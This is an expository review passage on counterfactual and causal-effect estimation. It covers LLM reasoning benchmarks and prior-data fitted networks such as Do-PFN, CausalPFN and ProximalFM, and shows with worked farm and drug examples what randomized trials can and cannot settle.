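*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to locate where models fail by separately testing four stages of counterfactual reasoning: identifying the variables, drawing the causal graph, recognizing the intervention and predicting the outcome. The tests use 11 datasets that cover everyday questions, logic, arithmetic, images and computer code.

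Drawing the causal graph seems to be the easiest step, with F1 scores mostly above 90%. Identifying the variables is harder, and performance depends a lot on the dataset. GPT-5 scored 87% to 92% on the different types of variable in CRASS, but only 66% to 72% on a code-generation dataset. Its scores for the final outcome ranged from 69% on the code-generation dataset to 88% on CRASS.

The high graph scores don't show that the models can discover causal structure, because Yang and colleagues give them the correct variables, already sorted into a cause, an outcome, an intermediate variable and a background factor such as family income. The graph then follows a fixed template, in which the cause affects the intermediate variable, which affects the outcome, and so on. Sorting the variables takes most of the causal judgement, and the models had more difficulty with that step.

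The outcome stage also requires less than a full counterfactual. In the paper's example, a student from a low-income family has no tutoring, studies 5 hours a week and scores 78 on an exam. With tutoring, the student would have studied 9 hours and scored 85. But the formula uses only tutoring and family income, so it would predict 85 for any low-income student given tutoring, including one who had scored 40 without it. Abduction would mean using the original score to infer something about this particular student.

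Yang and colleagues supply the correct answers from earlier stages when they test a later one, so mistakes can't build up. They also tried to improve the whole process. On CRASS, tools that help identify the variables raised GPT-5's final score by 1.8 points, better prompting for the later reasoning raised it by 6.2, and both together raised it by 9.0.

Ordinary text also makes it harder to establish the correct answer. In another example from Yang and colleagues, a person collapses while running a marathon, and the expected intermediate cause is dehydration. They count "overexertion" as a mistake because the text doesn't directly support it, but the text doesn't mention dehydration either. In an invented world, the generator's code would determine the correct answer, but here it is the annotators' best guess.

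A system could avoid some of these problems by translating the text into a program and running it. Astorga and colleagues tested this translation step in CauSim by having a small model convert the NIH Stroke Scale into code, and it succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts at best. They also gave the model two of the textbook probability networks, whose source material includes a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The model did better on these when it worked step by step, succeeding in 84 of 100 attempts on ASIA and 74 on CANCER, compared with 69 and 51 in one go.

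The easier cases are thus those where the source already lists each variable's causes. The stroke scale is written in prose, but it is an explicit set of scoring rules, far tidier than a patient's account of what happened. Astorga and colleagues judged success by comparing the structure with a reference program that GPT-5 wrote and the team checked by hand. If this small model had to translate the scale before answering each question, it would reach at most about 52% accuracy even if it then reasoned perfectly, again ignoring lucky guesses.

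## Can a network trained on random causal models estimate effects in real data?

A farmer with a ledger of irrigation and yields could skip the language model and give the ledger to a network that reads tables of numbers. Miller and colleagues' small transformers did this for worlds with a single arrow from X to Y. Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) do it on a much larger scale, training on huge numbers of synthetic datasets and then producing answers about a new dataset in one pass, without retraining. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) explains that, for every new problem, an analyst traditionally has to propose a causal mechanism, then choose and train a suitable estimator. A PFN that estimates causal effects would replace most of that work.

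### Learning from millions of invented datasets

The first PFNs made ordinary predictions. TabPFN, the best known, fills in a missing column of a table. In each round of training, a generator draws a world from its prior, produces a dataset from it and hides one case's outcome y. The network takes the rest of the dataset, D, and that case's features x, and outputs a probability distribution q for y. The penalty is −log q(y | x, D), which is small when q gives the true outcome a high probability. Training then adjusts the network slightly to reduce the penalty.

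The distribution with the lowest average penalty is the Bayesian posterior prediction:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, ψ) p(ψ | D) dψ

Here ψ is one of the worlds that the generator could have drawn. The formula averages the worlds' predictions, giving more weight to worlds that are more probable given the dataset.

Suppose a generator produces two kinds of farm equally often, and a certain ledger is three times as likely to come from the first kind. The hidden field yields 6 on the first kind of farm and 2 on the second. The hidden yield is therefore 6 in 75% of the training rounds with this ledger and 2 in the rest, so the network does best by giving those probabilities. The penalties push it towards this distribution, so it doesn't have to list the possible worlds or calculate their weights.

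TabPFN has performed very well on real prediction benchmarks despite training only on synthetic data, which is encouraging. But we can't check an estimated treatment effect against a held-out row of real data, as we can an ordinary prediction, because no row records the effect.

### Simulated interventions as targets

Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, keep this method but change what the network has to predict. Each round of their training has four steps:

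1. The generator draws a causal graph and an equation for each variable. An equation adds up the direct causes with random weights, applies one of three simple functions (such as squaring) and adds noise.
2. It runs this world without interference to produce an observational dataset of between 10 and 2,200 cases, some treated and some not.
3. It draws background variables for new cases and records their features before treatment. It then sets the treatment to 0 or 1 and computes the outcome with the same background variables.
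4. The network receives the observational dataset, a new case's features and its treatment, and predicts the outcome.

The network never receives the graph or the equations. It has only 7.3 million parameters, and training took 48 hours on one graphics card.

Robertson and colleagues use the network to predict the expected outcome under treatment and under control, then subtract the second from the first. The difference is an estimate of the conditional average treatment effect, which is the average effect among cases with the same recorded features.

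They also prove, in Proposition 1, that the training procedure minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of outcomes after the intervention and the network's predicted distribution. This divergence measures how much worse the network predicts than someone who knew the world's equations, and it is zero only if the two distributions match.

The average is over the generator's own worlds, so the proposition would hold even if those worlds looked nothing like real farms. Robertson and colleagues also stress that the proposition doesn't make every causal effect estimable. If the data leave an effect undetermined, the network can at best spread its probability over the possible answers.

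### Six invented cases and two real tables

The main test of Do-PFN uses six causal graphs, with 100 synthetic datasets for each. In the simplest graph, a recorded variable affects both the treatment and the outcome. Others have a variable between the treatment and the outcome, or a common cause that the dataset leaves out.

Two of the cases are named after standard ways of estimating an effect. Back-door adjustment compares treated and untreated units that have the same values of the common causes, such as irrigated and unirrigated fields with equally good soil. Front-door adjustment works without a record of soil quality if irrigation affects yield only through a recorded intermediate variable, such as moisture, that soil quality doesn't directly influence.

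Do-PFN predicted the outcomes of interventions significantly better than ordinary prediction methods, including TabPFN. It also beat a network that Robertson and colleagues had trained on the same worlds to predict ordinary outcomes, so training on simulated interventions did improve its predictions. It estimated effects more accurately than several standard causal methods, and about as well as the better of two models that received the true graph. Its predictions tended to be slightly too high both with and without treatment, but these errors largely cancelled when one prediction was subtracted from the other to estimate the effect.

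The test datasets used the same three functions and the same rule for drawing weights as the training datasets. The tests therefore show that Do-PFN can handle new samples from the kinds of world it was trained on, which is easier than handling real data. The published equations also appear to contain copying mistakes. They are identical for the back-door and front-door cases, so readers can't tell from them exactly what those two cases tested.

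Do-PFN even did better than the other prediction methods when a common cause was missing from the data, although the exact effect can't be determined in that case. Its intervals also contained the true outcome about as often as they should. But that rate is an average over simulated worlds, so the interval for one real farm is only as reliable as the assumption that the farm resembles the worlds the generator typically produces.

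The two real datasets are the Amazon sales and law school tables that Zhu and colleagues later used. The answers used for comparison again come from a DoWhy model, here fitted to a widely agreed graph. Do-PFN was closer to these answers than the methods that lacked the graph. The DoWhy models apparently used TabPFN for their equations, and Do-PFN has a very similar design, so some of the agreement may come from that similarity. Plain TabPFN did worse, however, so the similarity can't explain all of the agreement.

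Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly synthetic and that they haven't properly explored what happens when the prior doesn't match reality yet.

### What each prior assumes

The mix of worlds a generator produces matters most when the data fit more than one answer. For example, a generator might produce two kinds of farm. On the first, irrigation adds 2 to every field's yield, and farmers choose which fields to irrigate at random. On the second, irrigation does nothing, but farmers irrigate only the fields with better soil, which would yield 2 more anyway. If nobody records the soil, both kinds of farm can produce the same data. If 80% of the generated farms were the first kind, a network trained on them would estimate the effect as 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is wrong for both kinds.

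Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025) object in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that Do-PFN's prior includes worlds in which the effect is not identifiable, so the model's estimates may never converge to the true effect. Do-PFN can at least indicate this uncertainty by giving a wide range of answers.

*CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by leaving such worlds out. Its generator starts with a real or synthetic table and picks some columns as recorded features. It uses two other columns as the expected outcomes with and without treatment, and adds noise. A random rule then assigns the treatment using only the recorded features, so there can be no unrecorded common cause. Every case also has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. Statisticians call these two conditions together strong ignorability.

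Balazadeh and colleagues prove that, as the data grows, the ideal posterior estimate converges to the truth for almost every world in the prior if and only if all the worlds in the prior have identifiable expected outcomes. They conclude that a designer should exclude the unidentifiable worlds and then make the prior as broad as possible, because the guarantee doesn't cover worlds outside the prior.

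In the farming example, CausalPFN's prior excludes the second kind of farm, so the network's estimate would approach 2 for both kinds. That is correct for the first kind, but the true effect for the second is zero, and the network would become more confident in the wrong answer as the ledger grew.

In CausalFM, Ma and colleagues give each estimation strategy its own prior and train a separate network for it. One network is for problems where back-door adjustment is valid, and another is for problems where front-door adjustment is valid. A third uses an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by changing who receives the treatment. A lottery for cheap pumps could be an instrument for irrigation. If winners irrigate 40 percentage points more often than losers and their fields yield 0.8 more on average, the estimated effect of irrigation is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2.

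CausalFM users have to know which strategy is valid. Ma and colleagues consider this a proper division of labour, in which people who know the subject justify the assumptions and the network does the statistics.

| Network | Worlds in its prior | What happens if the ledger omits a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | Many graphs, some with unrecorded common causes | It gives a range of answers that may never narrow to the truth |
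| CausalPFN | Only worlds without unrecorded common causes | It can become confident in a wrong answer |
| CausalFM | One estimation strategy for each network | It can find the right answer if the user has, say, a valid instrument and picks the matching network |

*Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (Danisman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate option, a network called Use What You Know. Its prior is about as broad as Do-PFN's, but users can enter whatever they know about which variables influence which others.

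### Real people with simulated outcomes

Balazadeh and colleagues tested CausalPFN on 310 tasks from three standard collections, IHDP, ACIC and Lalonde, where it had the best average rank of the methods they compared. They ranked methods by how closely the estimated effects matched the true ones across different kinds of people. A trial can't measure those true effects, so the tests need simulated outcomes.

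The IHDP benchmark is named after a real trial but doesn't use its results. The Infant Health and Development Program was a randomized trial at eight sites that offered home visits and other support to the families of premature babies. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) explains that a statistician later replaced the measured outcomes with ones simulated from the recorded features of the babies and their families. The simulation formulas use only these features, so the benchmark has no unrecorded common cause. In that paper's comparison, which included Do-PFN, CausalPFN estimated the average effect more accurately than the other existing methods but less accurately than the paper's new estimator.

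The table shows where the answers come from in several tests of these networks.

| Test | What is real | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon sales and law school | The recorded data | A model fitted to an agreed graph |
| IHDP | Features of premature babies and their families | Outcomes simulated from chosen formulas |
| ACIC 2016 | Features from a study of pregnancy and birth | Treatments and outcomes from rules that researchers designed |
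| Lalonde, in its RealCause version | Features of people in a job-training study and in surveys | Treatments and earnings from a model fitted to the data |
| Trials with an outcome measured before treatment | Everything | The effect must be zero |

The Lalonde data come from a job-training programme that researchers evaluated with a randomized trial, which gave a real experimental estimate of the programme's average effect. The simulated version replaces that estimate with a known effect for every kind of person. This allows a more detailed test, but only on data that a model generated.

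IHDP, ACIC and the RealCause version of Lalonde all suit methods that assume every important common cause is in the table. CausalPFN's training worlds satisfy the same assumption. Its good results are therefore evidence that it can handle realistic features and unfamiliar formulas, but they can't show how it performs when an important common cause wasn't recorded.

Balazadeh and colleagues also tested the network on uplift modelling, which means choosing the people whom a treatment or an offer will affect most. A randomized trial can check these choices against real outcomes. If the choices are good, treated and untreated people should differ more in their outcomes among those the network ranks highest. The researchers describe CausalPFN's performance on this task as competitive, a more modest claim than they make for the simulated outcomes.

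### The same world with different records

These networks are difficult to compare because each team tests its own on different worlds. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tests Do-PFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM on the same synthetic worlds and changes only which columns the networks can see. One version of the table includes the common cause, while others replace it with an intermediate variable, an instrument or some indirect measurements. The cases and their true effects stay the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the available information and how well the network uses it.

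None of the three networks was consistently best, and their ranking varied a lot between versions. The comparison is demanding because some versions required strategies that a given network had never trained on. Jung and colleagues accept this because they wanted to see what happens when the available information changes.

They also changed the worlds themselves. In some tests, they altered part of a world's mechanism but not the treatment's effect, so a good method's estimate should have stayed the same. In others, they changed the effect, and the estimate should have moved by the same amount. Each network failed in a different pattern. Some of these errors would be easy to miss in an ordinary accuracy score, because a network can be close to the truth on average and still respond to the wrong changes.

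A simpler method uses TabPFN only for ordinary predictions and combines them with a textbook formula. It was competitive with the causal networks and beat several of them. With the pump lottery, for example, TabPFN would predict yield and irrigation for winners and losers, and the formula would divide the difference in yield by the difference in irrigation. Both this method and CausalFM need a person to say which strategy is valid. Once someone has, training on simulated interventions doesn't clearly add much.

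Jung and colleagues then tested the methods on three real randomized trials by asking for the effect of a treatment on something measured before the treatment began. A treatment can't change the past, so the true effect is known to be zero for every person. In an HIV trial, the measurement was patients' starting count of CD4 immune cells. In two trials of bonuses for unemployed people who found work, it was their earlier earnings. The most accurate method varied by dataset.

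We rarely know the counterfactual outcome of a real individual, and we know it here only because the question is trivial. A method that always answered "zero" would get a perfect score. Because the treatments were random, the trials can show whether a network reports effects that don't exist, but not whether an unrecorded common cause would bias its estimates.

### When the common cause is missing

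Unrecorded common causes are the most obvious way for real data to violate CausalPFN's prior. In *PROXIMALFM*, Muller, Kharel and colleagues (2026) train a PFN for tables that contain proxies, which are indirect measurements of the unrecorded cause.

On the farm, one proxy for soil quality might be the farmer's rating of each field. The rating can influence which fields get water, but it doesn't directly affect the crop. Another might be how many weeds grew in each field last year. Weeds can reduce the yield, but this year's irrigation can't have caused them. Neither proxy is accurate enough to replace a soil test, but under certain assumptions the two together contain enough information to separate the effect of irrigation from that of the soil.

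The user has to specify which columns hold each kind of proxy, because the network can't infer this from the data. The proxies must also contain enough information about the missing variable, a condition called completeness. Observational data can't confirm that this condition holds. Muller and colleagues can't strictly guarantee it even in the data they generate, so they make it more likely by giving the proxies more dimensions than the missing variable.

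ProximalFM was competitive throughout tests on 288 datasets with real features but simulated proxies, treatments and outcomes. Its advantage was clearest in larger datasets where the missing variable had a strong influence and the proxies were poor. CausalPFN did surprisingly well when it could use the proxies as ordinary features, but it got worse under those same conditions, where including the proxies left too much of the bias.

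In the most difficult setting, which also had nonlinear mechanisms, ProximalFM's accuracy improved little beyond 2,048 cases, the largest dataset size in its training. Its accuracy stayed close to that of predicting the same average effect for everyone, so it was of little use for telling who would benefit more. A conventional method that trains afresh on each dataset kept improving and overtook it. Training ProximalFM further on datasets of up to 5,000 cases helped only slightly.

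A bigger problem was that ProximalFM's intervals were too narrow on the partly real datasets, and this got worse as the number of cases grew. On new datasets from its own generator, the intervals contained the true effect about as often as they should. On the partly real datasets, the intervals shrank faster than the errors did, so a narrow interval from a large dataset was not the good sign a user would normally take it to be.

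Muller and colleagues also tried ProximalFM on Causal Chambers, a physical device with a known causal graph. This was their first test of it on a real system, and the advantage it had shown in simulations didn't appear. Methods that assume no missing common cause estimated the average effects better than ProximalFM and the other proxy methods did. The test was small, with twelve configurations of one system and 1,000 observations for each, and ProximalFM had been trained to estimate conditional effects instead of overall averages.

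### Records that run over time

Many real datasets follow the same units over time, and an effect may take hours or months to appear. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (Talupula and Sharma, 2026) presents TCPFN, a PFN for such data intended mainly for factories. Talupula and Sharma work for ProfitOps, which has applied the network to a paper mill.

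Their prior deliberately includes worlds in which the treatment has no effect, some of them with a common cause that makes it look as if it did. For each pair of variables, the network estimates an effect, the probability that the true effect is zero and the probability that the effect is identifiable. It combines them into a score for how likely one variable is to influence the other:

score = |estimated effect| × (1 − probability of no effect) × probability of being identifiable

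If the estimated effect is 2, the probability of no effect is 90%, and the probability that the effect is identifiable is 50%, the score would be 2 × (1 − 0.9) × 0.5 = 0.1.

The two probabilities can be useful warnings, but they come from the same synthetic training as the estimate. The two farms with identical ledgers would get identical warnings, even though irrigation works on only one. Talupula and Sharma call these outputs learned heuristics without formal guarantees.

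Most of TCPFN's benchmark results measure whether the network finds the right links, not whether it estimates the size of an effect accurately. The metric is AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen true link above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. TCPFN scored 0.96 on an industrial benchmark with 52 variables, where an established method that fits each dataset separately scored 1.00. It scored 0.93 on a water-treatment system and 0.98 on a network of rivers. On the Sachs protein data, which aren't really a time series, it scored only 0.63, though two conventional methods scored below 0.5.

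Such high scores can be misleading when true links are rare. TCPFN scored 0.97 on a lathe with 104 variables and 104 true links, but because there are more than 10,000 possible links, the average true link still ranked below about 300 false ones. The network predicted 160 links, of which at least 56 must be wrong. That is far more manageable for an engineer than the 6,164 links from Granger causality, a standard method that tests whether one series helps predict another.

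TCPFN was poor at predicting how an effect develops over time. The correlation between its predicted curves and the true ones was close to zero on average, a serious weakness in a network designed for time-series data. At the paper mill, TCPFN searched for links among 1,275 variables in six hours. Nobody knows the mill's true causal graph, so Talupula and Sharma present the links it found as ideas for engineers to investigate, not as a test of accuracy.

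### Fields like this one

Almost all of these tests concern average effects, either for everyone or for cases with the same recorded features. Experiments can check such effects.

Do-PFN can't carry out the abduction needed to answer a question about a particular field, because its input for a new case includes the recorded features and the treatment but not the observed outcome. In the original farming world, even a perfect network of this kind would predict 4 for the unirrigated field that yielded 3, when the right answer is 6.

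Ma and colleagues note that the distinction between interventional and counterfactual distributions isn't relevant for their methods. Muller and colleagues decided against training ProximalFM on the difference between each simulated unit's two potential outcomes. The spread of those differences depends on how a unit's two outcomes are related, which normally can't be learned from real data, so the network would only have learned the relationship built into their data generator. Instead, they keep a unit's recorded features fixed, rerun the simulated world many times with newly drawn background variables, and train the network on the average difference.

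Danisman and colleagues train networks on both potential outcomes of each simulated unit, so the networks can give a distribution for the effect on an individual. Even a perfect randomized trial could not fully check that distribution.

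## Which counterfactuals does the choice of synthetic worlds decide?

A trial shows only one of a patient's two potential outcomes, so a network that predicts both must learn from its training worlds how the two are related. Two very small worlds show how much can depend on that relationship.

In a hypothetical drug trial, a coin toss decides who gets the drug. T is 1 for patients who get it and 0 for the rest, and Y is 1 for patients who recover and 0 for the rest. Each patient also has an unobservable background variable U, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In world A, Y = U. In world B, Y = T XOR U, so a patient recovers if exactly one of T and U is 1.

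| | Patients with U = 0 | Patients with U = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| World A, without the drug | Stay ill | Recover |
| World A, with the drug | Stay ill | Recover |
| World B, without the drug | Stay ill | Recover |
| World B, with the drug | Recover | Stay ill |

The drug does nothing in world A. In world B, it cures everyone who would have stayed ill and prevents the recovery of everyone who would have got better. Yet half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover in both worlds. A trial with a million patients would give the same results in either world and show an average effect of zero.

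An untreated patient who stayed ill must have U = 0 in both worlds. With the drug, this patient would certainly have stayed ill in world A and certainly have recovered in world B.

Suppose a generator draws world A 80% of the time and world B 20% of the time, and we train a prior-data fitted network (PFN) on the results. For any dataset D, the probability that it came from world B is

p(B | D) = 0.2 × p(D | B) / [0.8 × p(D | A) + 0.2 × p(D | B)]

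The two worlds produce every dataset with the same probability, so p(D | A) and p(D | B) cancel and leave 0.2, the probability that the generator draws world B. The ideal network gives this patient a 0.2 chance of recovery with the drug, however many cases the data contain. The correct probability is 0 in world A and 1 in world B. If the generator had drawn world B 80% of the time, the network's estimate from the same data would be 0.8.

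A test on new worlds from the same generator would not reveal a problem, because in those worlds 20% of such patients really would have recovered. A randomized trial could have distinguished between the two farms with the same ledger in the earlier example, but no trial can make the equivalent distinction here.

### What "almost always" means

The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that this is normal. For almost every causal model, there is another that gives the same results in every possible experiment but disagrees about at least one counterfactual. Likewise, even complete observations leave some experimental results undetermined. Answering a counterfactual question therefore usually requires some prior knowledge or assumption about counterfactuals.

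"Almost" here has the technical meaning that exceptions to the theorem exist, but a generator that draws its probabilities from a continuous range has zero chance of producing one. In the same way, a number picked at random between 0 and 1 could be exactly one half, but the chance of that is zero.

An exception might be a lamp that always lights when its switch is on and never when it is off. If the lamp is dark and the switch is off, we know it would have lit with the switch on. If the lamp instead does the wrong thing 1% of the time in each position, the answer is no longer fully determined, but the probability that it would have lit must still be between about 99% and 100%. The theorem doesn't establish how wide the range is or that every counterfactual is undetermined. It also describes the space of all mathematical models, not how often each kind occurs in nature, and engineers design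 many devices to behave almost like the lamp.

A causal graph would distinguish world A from world B, because only B has an arrow from T to Y. But two models can have the same graph and the same probabilities and still imply different counterfactuals.

### Two generators, two answers

The generators behind RLCausal and CauGym are an example. Suppose treatment is assigned at random, and 30% of untreated patients and 60% of treated patients recover. How likely is it that an untreated patient who stayed ill would have recovered with treatment? Neither paper works through this case, so the answers below are calculations from their definitions.

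Lu and colleagues give each row of a table its own background variable, so the patient's illness provides no information about the variable that applies with treatment. The answer is therefore 60%, the ordinary recovery rate with treatment.

Under the rule Chen and colleagues use, a patient recovers if a single random number falls below 0.3 without treatment or below 0.6 with it. Our untreated patient stayed ill, so the number must be above 0.3. Treatment would have worked if the number lies between 0.3 and 0.6, which has a probability of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%.

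The table shows what each rule implies for 100 patients. It includes a third rule that fits the same recovery rates, but under which treatment harms as many people as possible.

| | Shared threshold (CauGym) | Independent rows (RLCausal) | Most harm possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| Recover only with treatment | 30 | 42 | 60 |
| Recover only without treatment | 0 | 12 | 30 |
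| Stay ill either way | 40 | 28 | 10 |
| Answer for our patient | 30/70 = 43% | 42/70 = 60% | 60/70 = 86% |

In every column, 30 patients recover without treatment and 60 recover with it, so a trial can't show which column is right. The differences could matter to a court asking whether treatment would more likely than not have saved the patient, because the answer is yes under RLCausal's rule but no under CauGym's. A doctor would also want to know whether the treatment harms nobody or 12 people in every 100.

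Independent rows are a strong assumption, though they may look neutral. They imply that a patient who failed to recover without treatment has the same chance of recovering with it as anyone else. For most diseases, we expect some patients to be more seriously ill and therefore less likely to recover with or without treatment.

Both answer keys can be right despite the disagreement, because RLCausal's prompts state the rule for the background variables, and CauGym's questions of this type ask for the lower and upper bounds, which are 43% and 86% here whichever rule produced the data. Real questions don't state a rule, and the answer can depend on which one is used. For the bishop who kept his post, CauGym's rule would give about 12% instead of 19% with the same tables.

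### A third convention

Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed another rule, the Gumbel-max model, in 2019. Each possible outcome i gets a score

log pᵢ + Gᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the outcome and Gᵢ is a random number from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel. The outcome with the highest score happens. To compute a counterfactual, we keep the random numbers that are consistent with what happened and substitute the new probabilities.

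With only two possible outcomes, this works out to the same answer as a shared threshold, so our patient again has a 43% chance. The rules diverge when there are more outcomes. Suppose 20% of untreated patients get well, 50% stay ill and 30% die, compared with 60%, 30% and 10% of treated patients. For an untreated patient who stayed ill, the three rules give these probabilities under treatment:

| Rule | Gets well | Stays ill | Dies |
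|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rows | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Gumbel-max | 44% | 56% | 0% |
| Shared threshold, with outcomes ordered from well to dead | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The Gumbel-max rule excludes death because treatment makes death less likely relative to staying ill. The rule satisfies counterfactual stability, which means that an outcome can change to another only if the other has become relatively more likely. This property seems reasonable for this patient, but many different models have it, including the threshold model in the last row.

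Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, point out that much of the work on counterfactuals in sequences of decisions assumes a fixed model, typically Gumbel-max, and that this can lead to invalid conclusions. They study systems whose probability of moving from one state to another depends on the chosen action, such as a patient with sepsis whose doctor adjusts the dose at each step.

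### Training on both outcomes

The causal networks in the previous section mostly learn from one outcome per simulated unit. Danisman and colleagues object that simulated data needn't share this limitation of real data, since the generator can compute both outcomes. In their method, joint learning, the generator computes both using the same background values. The network receives a dataset and a new unit's features, then returns a grid of probabilities, with rows for the outcome without treatment and columns for the outcome with it. Training uses the same kind of penalty as other PFNs, applied to the true pair of outcomes.

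In the farming world, where Y = S(1 + I), a perfect network's grid would give a probability of 1/3 to each of the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). The average effect is 2. If we know that a field yielded 3 without irrigation, we can read its yield with irrigation, 6, from that row. Do-PFN's separate predictions would cover the same yields but wouldn't show which yield without irrigation is paired with which yield with it.

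The missing piece is the cross-world correlation ρ, the correlation between the two potential outcomes among units with the same recorded features. In a particular causal model, the variance of the individual effect among those units is

v = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the outcomes with and without treatment. Suppose both are 2, the average effect is 1, and the outcomes follow a normal distribution. If ρ is 1, the variance is zero and every unit gains exactly 1. If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 4 and treatment harms about 31% of units. If ρ is 0, the variance is 8 and it harms about 36%. A trial would give the same averages and the same spread of outcomes in all three cases.

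Networks that learn one outcome at a time don't provide ρ, and the usual default is to treat the outcomes as independent, which sets ρ to zero. A user could enter a different value, but Danisman and colleagues show that even the true ρ may give the wrong variance for the effect. In their example, shared noise with a variance of 1 moves both outcomes equally, so the true ρ is 1. The network's estimates of the average outcome under each treatment also have independent errors, each with a variance of 1. Subtracting one outcome from the other cancels the noise but not these errors, so the variance of the effect is 1 + 1 = 2. Setting ρ to 1 gives a variance of 0, because it treats the errors as perfectly correlated too, and setting it to 0 gives 4.

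Joint learning also penalizes errors in the effect more heavily during training. If a network gets the average effect wrong by e, the penalty rises by at least about e²/(2v) under joint learning, compared with e²/(4(σ₀² + σ₁²)) when training on one outcome. With standard deviations of 2 and a correlation of 0.5, these increases are e²/8 and e²/32, so joint learning penalizes the same error four times as much.

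### What joint learning improved

Danisman and colleagues applied the method to Do-PFN, to CausalPFN, and to Use What You Know with and without information about the causal graph. They kept each network's prior and changed the training target. For comparison, they gave the single-outcome versions assumed correlations of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Their main measure is an interval score, where lower is better. It is the width of the network's 95% interval for the individual effect, plus 40 times the distance from the interval to the true effect if the true effect lies outside it.

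| Test | True correlation between a unit's outcomes | Result of joint learning |
|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN's six causal cases | About 1 wherever it could be computed | Interval scores 55–77% lower for Do-PFN and Use What You Know, but higher for CausalPFN |
| ComplexMech, random causal models | Varied, usually high where it could be computed | Interval scores 18–78% lower for every network |
| RealCause, simulated outcomes for real people | About 0 | Compared with assuming independence, scores 14–27% higher in two of four comparisons and no clear difference in the others |
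| Twins, real pairs of babies | About 0.6 between siblings | Squared error 22–48% lower |

On the six causal cases, joint learning beat the single-outcome versions of Do-PFN and Use What You Know even when those versions were given the true correlation, as we would expect from the variance example. It also reduced Do-PFN's error in estimating the effect by 40% on the six cases and by 62% on ComplexMech, and reduced that of Use What You Know by 11% to 51%.

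CausalPFN benefited less from joint learning. A grid for two outcomes needs many more cells, so Danisman and colleagues limited the number by making each cell wider. CausalPFN's cells became 32 times wider, and about half of its training outcomes fell within two of them. When the single-outcome version used equally wide cells, joint learning gave interval scores 6–44% lower on the six cases. CausalPFN also had less accuracy to gain because its original training target already leaves out much of the noise.

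Some of the improvement could have come from training on twice as many outcomes. To test this, the researchers trained control networks on both outcomes of every unit as separate examples. On the six cases, the joint versions of Do-PFN and Use What You Know still had interval scores between 2.2 and 5.8 times lower than the controls. On ComplexMech, Do-PFN's advantage over the control disappeared except when the control was used with an assumed correlation of 1, so the pairing didn't always matter as much.

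RealCause shows that joint learning can bring in a wrong correlation from its prior. Its simulator draws a person's two outcomes independently, so a network that assumes independence happens to be right. Joint learning's intervals were no better or somewhat worse, but it improved many of the estimates of average effects and cut Do-PFN's relative error from 0.89 to 0.31.

### Twins as counterfactuals

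The Twins test comes closest to checking the correlation against real data. It uses records of 11,984 pairs of same-sex twins born in the United States between 1989 and 1991, all weighing under 2 kg. The "treatment" is being the heavier twin, and the outcome is whether the baby died within a year. The network receives one twin's outcome and predicts the other's.

Joint learning cut the error of every network, but the comparison favors it. The single-outcome networks' errors are averaged over every correlation the data allow, including strongly negative ones. Few people who know the data describe twins would assume that one baby's death makes the other's less likely. With a correlation near the reported range of 0.5 to 0.7, the single-outcome networks did about as well as the joint ones. When Danisman and colleagues restricted the assumed correlations to between −0.4 and 0.8, joint learning's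 advantage shrank to 7–37%.

Twins share parents and a pregnancy, but they are also different people, so the heavier twin's outcome doesn't show what would have happened to the lighter one at a higher weight. The test shows that the networks' priors contain a correlation that helps predict a sibling's outcome, but nobody can measure how close it is to the correlation between one baby's two potential outcomes.

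### What data can confirm and what the prior supplies

Danisman and colleagues state that real data can't identify the cross-world correlation. They also argue that a joint network estimates the spread of the individual effect better as it sees more data, because causal models that don't fit lose weight. Both claims are true. For example, if a dataset shows that yields vary more on irrigated fields, and worlds with that pattern usually have a certain correlation in the prior, the network can use the pattern to improve its estimate. But more data can't help it choose between models that fit the data equally well.

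Their convergence result reflects this limitation. As the dataset grows, the joint prediction approaches a prior-weighted average over all models that would produce the same data. In the drug example, the correlation between a patient's two outcomes is 1 in world A and −1 in world B. With the 80/20 generator, the network's predictions would settle at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, which is wrong in both worlds.

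Different priors lead the networks to different correlations. When Danisman and colleagues tested each joint network on its own kind of world, the typical correlation for a dataset ranged from about 0 to above 0.9 for Do-PFN and Use What You Know, but only from 0.01 to 0.30 for CausalPFN. The wide cells explain part of that difference. The rest comes from CausalPFN's generator, in which the two expected outcomes vary partly independently. Its designers had no reason to worry about this, because they were training the network on one outcome at a time.

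| Quantity | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Average yield with and without irrigation | A randomized trial |
| Average effect among fields with the same recorded features | A large enough randomized trial |
| Spread of yields with irrigation, and without it | A randomized trial |
| Correlation between one field's two yields | The prior, or another assumption |
| Share of fields that irrigation harms | A trial sets limits, and an assumption picks a value between them |

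Users could therefore check an improvement in average estimates. The individual intervals are harder to judge, and a good score on synthetic worlds shows that a network's correlation suits those worlds. Danisman and colleagues recommend that benchmarks cover a range of correlations, and they varied the correlation in one of their experiments. Do-PFN's joint version scored better in 75% of comparisons even when the true correlation was negative. Its prior seldom produces negative correlations, so much of that advantage must come from something else, such as better estimates of the effect.

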